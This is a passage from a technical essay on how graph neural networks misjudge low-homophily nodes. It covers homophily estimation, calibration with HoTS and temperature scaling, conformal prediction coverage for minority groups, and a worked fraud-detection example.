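For D, the cardiology paper with one cardiology neighbour and two genetics neighbours, correct predictions give log(2/3), or −0.41. Suppose instead that the GNN wrongly predicts genetics for D because most of its neighbours are genetics papers. Two neighbours then agree with D and one does not, so the measure becomes +0.41, and the error makes D look like an ordinary homophilic paper.

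When homophily is estimated from predicted labels in a two-class graph, a node with homophily h gets an estimate of 1 − h if the model misclassifies it but classifies its neighbours correctly. In the earlier example, a model that used only the neighbours' average misclassified 99.6% of minority nodes, so nearly all of them would appear to have a homophily of 0.8 instead of the true 0.2.

With more classes, the problem is worst when a node's neighbours share the same wrong class. If the neighbours are spread over many classes, the node appears heterophilic whichever class the model predicts.

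A feature-only model avoids this error because misleading neighbours cannot affect its predictions. But it makes other errors, so most of the nodes flagged as unusual could still be typical, as with the gate that assigns nodes to experts.

*HoTS* (Tae, Hwang and Lee, 2026) trains a separate GCN to estimate local homophily. Its training targets come only from nodes and neighbours whose labels are known. In the paper's experiments, 30% of nodes have known labels, so a node with three neighbours has about a 34% chance of having no labelled neighbours. If only one neighbour is labelled, the target can only be 0 or 1.

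Some errors would probably remain even with better targets. Most nodes whose neighbours look like genetics papers are themselves genetics papers, so a GCN could easily give D a high homophily estimate.

Tae and colleagues analyse what happens when estimates contain random noise. In their theory, the correction that a node's confidence needs is inversely proportional to its normalised homophily, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. With noisy estimates, the best-fitting exponent on a logarithmic scale is

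V / (V + τ²)

where V is the variance of the true values and τ² is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the exponent is one half. In simulated graphs, the fitted exponent fell from 1.01 with exact values to 0.18 with the most noise.

This calculation assumes that the noise is independent of the true homophily. D's error is not independent, because it comes from D's unusual neighbours. A smaller exponent would weaken the correction for every node, but developers still could not tell from it that D needs a larger correction than a typical paper. They can check for this problem by setting aside some labelled nodes and comparing their true and estimated homophily, looking separately at nodes with low homophily.

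### Confidence scores within groups

Another approach is to rely on the model's confidence, usually the highest probability it gives to any class. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the differences between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

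A model can be well calibrated on average and still be badly overconfident on minority nodes. Suppose 10% of nodes are in the minority, and a model has 80% confidence in every prediction but is right for 85% of majority nodes and 35% of minority nodes. Its overall accuracy is then 80%, which matches its confidence, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though its confidence is 45 points too high on the minority.

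Tae and colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing test nodes with similar prediction confidence but different true homophily. On most of their datasets, predictions were correct more often for the nodes with higher homophily. The differences were clear on homophilic and large graphs but mixed on heterophilic ones, much like the accuracy gaps.

*What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* also found that calibration error tends to be much lower for nodes whose neighbours strongly agree with them. Because the study measured agreement between predicted classes, a misclassified paper like D can fall in the group with strong agreement, and that group's low average error is little reason to trust the prediction for D.

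Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides the model's class scores by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A higher temperature lowers confidence without changing the predicted class. *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning* (2025) found that this kind of correction reduced overall expected calibration error (ECE) on two datasets but left some groups of nodes poorly calibrated. On Cora, calibration error within classes increased.

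Grouping nodes by degree can reveal similar problems. Tae and colleagues found that a GAT on Reddit had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.0% overall after temperature scaling, but 3.2% when they measured it by degree. With CaGCN, which uses a second GNN to adjust confidence, the ECE was 0.5% overall and 0.7% by degree.

HoTS gives each node its own temperature, based on its estimated homophily and on how concentrated the model's scores are. The theory behind it uses a random graph in which each node has d neighbours. With two classes, the correct temperature is proportional to

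1 / (1 + d(2h − 1))

For nodes with ten neighbours, the denominator is 7 when h is 0.8 and 3 when h is 0.6. The less homophilic node therefore needs a temperature 2.3 times as high. The denominator is negative below a homophily of 0.45, the same threshold below which Loveland and colleagues' simplified GCN, trained on a homophilic graph, misclassifies every node.

The model's predictions for those nodes need to be reversed, and temperature scaling cannot do that. Even a very high temperature would only lower the model's confidence to about 50%.

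HoTS avoids negative temperatures by ignoring the sign of the homophily signal. It first rescales the estimate for the number of classes K:

normalised homophily = (Kh − 1) / (K − 1)

HoTS then takes the absolute value of this signal, so a strongly negative signal lowers the temperature just as a strongly positive one does. On PubMed, which has three classes, the normalised value is −0.5 for a paper with no neighbours in its own class and +0.5 for a paper with two thirds of its neighbours in its own class. If the estimates were exact and the scores equally concentrated, HoTS would give both papers the same temperature, even though the first is in the rare tail. Tae and colleagues say that this rule is for stability and does not approximate the correct answer when the signal is negative.

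Across 18 datasets, HoTS reduced average expected calibration error (ECE) to 4.8%, compared with 6.0% for ordinary temperature scaling. About 73% of that difference comes from Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin, which have only 183 to 251 nodes each. On ogbn-arxiv, HoTS had an ECE of 1.5%, compared with 1.3% for a method that uses only the concentration of the scores. These averages are useful for comparing calibration methods, but they do not show whether confidence is reliable for low-homophily nodes.

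Confidence can also help decide which predictions a person should check. When Tae and colleagues set aside the 30% of predictions with the lowest confidence, average accuracy rose from 67.4% on all predictions to 73.6% on the rest, before any calibration. With HoTS, accuracy on the rest was 73.8%. Sending uncertain cases for review is worthwhile, but adding estimated homophily made little difference to the choice of cases. A reviewer would still miss nodes like D if the model were confidently wrong about them.

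### Prediction sets within groups

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible classes instead of a single class. The developer chooses a coverage level, such as 90%, and the method guarantees that the sets contain the true class at least that often on average.

Conformal prediction uses labelled calibration nodes that the model has not trained on. It calculates a score for each node, such as one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class. With 99 calibration nodes and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The prediction set for a new node contains every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

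Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee requires calibration and test nodes to be interchangeable, as they are after a random split. Even then, the guarantee applies only to average coverage across all nodes. If a tenth of the nodes are in the minority, prediction sets that cover 95% of majority nodes and 45% of minority nodes have an overall coverage of 90%.

In *GRAPHLCP*, Baghershahi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that coverage correlates strongly with homophily, and that standard prediction sets contain the true label too rarely for low-homophily nodes. They note that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every individual node from a finite sample.

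The method gives more weight to calibration nodes close to the test node in the graph. It also adds links between nodes with similar representations, so that sparse areas have more calibration nodes within reach. On seven regression and six classification datasets, it kept the required average coverage and improved coverage in the worst-covered slices of the data.

Rare groups are harder to protect in this way. *GRAPHLCP* builds on a theorem that guarantees coverage in a group of at least

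target coverage − c / (share of nodes in the group)

The value of c depends on how well the method separates the group from other nodes. If c is 0.02 and the target is 90%, guaranteed coverage is 86% for a group with half the nodes but only 70% for a group with a tenth. These are lower limits, so actual coverage may be higher.

Using nearby calibration nodes also helps only if the model has similar problems with them. If D is the one mixed paper in an otherwise homophilic part of the graph, calibrating on its neighbours will give a threshold that suits typical papers. *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (2022) calibrates with nearby nodes. It improved coverage within groups compared with the standard method, but left heterophilic networks for future work. Its method can also produce large prediction sets in sparse networks, where few calibration nodes are close by.

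Some methods assume homophily more directly. DAPS, for example, spreads scores between neighbours, assuming they tend to share a class. On heterophilic graphs, *HeAD-CP* (2026) found that this made prediction sets up to 10.6% less efficient than sets built from the original scores. Less efficient sets are larger, so they are less useful even if they meet the coverage target.

*HeAD-CP* instead adjusts the spreading at each node using the GNN's own class probabilities, so it needs no extra labels. It has three variants for different levels of homophily. Choosing among them without labels still gives worse results than choosing with full knowledge of the answers.

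Developers can give guarantees more easily for groups they can identify in advance. They can calculate a separate threshold for nodes in each range of degree if each range has enough calibration nodes. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) does something similar for communities, groups of nodes with many links to each other and few to the rest of the graph. If an algorithm can recover the true communities, coverage within each one can approach the target as the graph grows.

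But a community with 90% coverage overall can contain a minority of nodes with poor coverage. Grouping nodes by estimated homophily has the same weakness. The guarantee would apply to the nodes that appear homophilic as a group, including any that appear so only because the model misclassified them.

### Fraud detection

Baghershahi and colleagues list fraud detection among the high-stakes uses of GNNs, where a prediction needs a reliable measure of uncertainty. Fraudulent accounts are rare, and many deal mostly with ordinary customers, so they can be both a rare class and a rare structural pattern.

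Suppose a payment network has 10,000 accounts with ten links each, and 100 of the accounts are fraudulent. Thirty of these form a ring, each with eight of its ten links to other members. The other 70 link only to ordinary accounts. Average local homophily is about 98%, because ordinary accounts link almost entirely to one another.

A model that labels every account as ordinary is 99% accurate but finds no fraud. Now suppose a GNN gives these results:

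| Accounts | Number | Labelled fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, in the ring | 30 | 27 |
| Fraudulent, outside the ring | 70 | 7 |
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 50 |

Its accuracy is 98.8%, slightly lower than that of the useless model. It finds 34% of the fraud, which is more informative but also an average. The model finds 90% of the fraudulent accounts in the ring and only 10% of those outside it. If criminals stopped forming rings, it would find much less of the fraud, even with the same number of fraudulent accounts.

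A coverage guarantee could be equally misleading. A method that gave every account the prediction set "ordinary" would have 99% coverage while missing every case of fraud. Calibrating each class separately would fix this for each class as a whole, but the sets could still contain the right answer for nearly all the accounts in the ring and for far fewer of those outside it.

A bank could estimate these differences from cases that investigators have confirmed, but its records may be incomplete. If most of a ring is undiscovered, its known members will appear to deal mainly with ordinary accounts, and their local homophily will look lower than it is. The bank also cannot measure how often it misses fraud if investigators check only the accounts that the model flags. It would need to investigate a random sample of the unflagged accounts as well, and because fraud is rare, the sample would have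 to be large. In this example, 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged accounts would contain about seven fraudulent ones.

Benchmark results give little guidance on how large these problems are in practice. Of the 18 datasets in *HoTS*, the closest to practical use is Tolokers, a network of crowdsourcing workers. Overall ECE there was 4.2% with temperature scaling, 3.3% with HoTS and 2.0% with another method. These figures are averages over all workers, so they do not show how far to trust a prediction about a banned worker whose neighbours are mostly in good standing.
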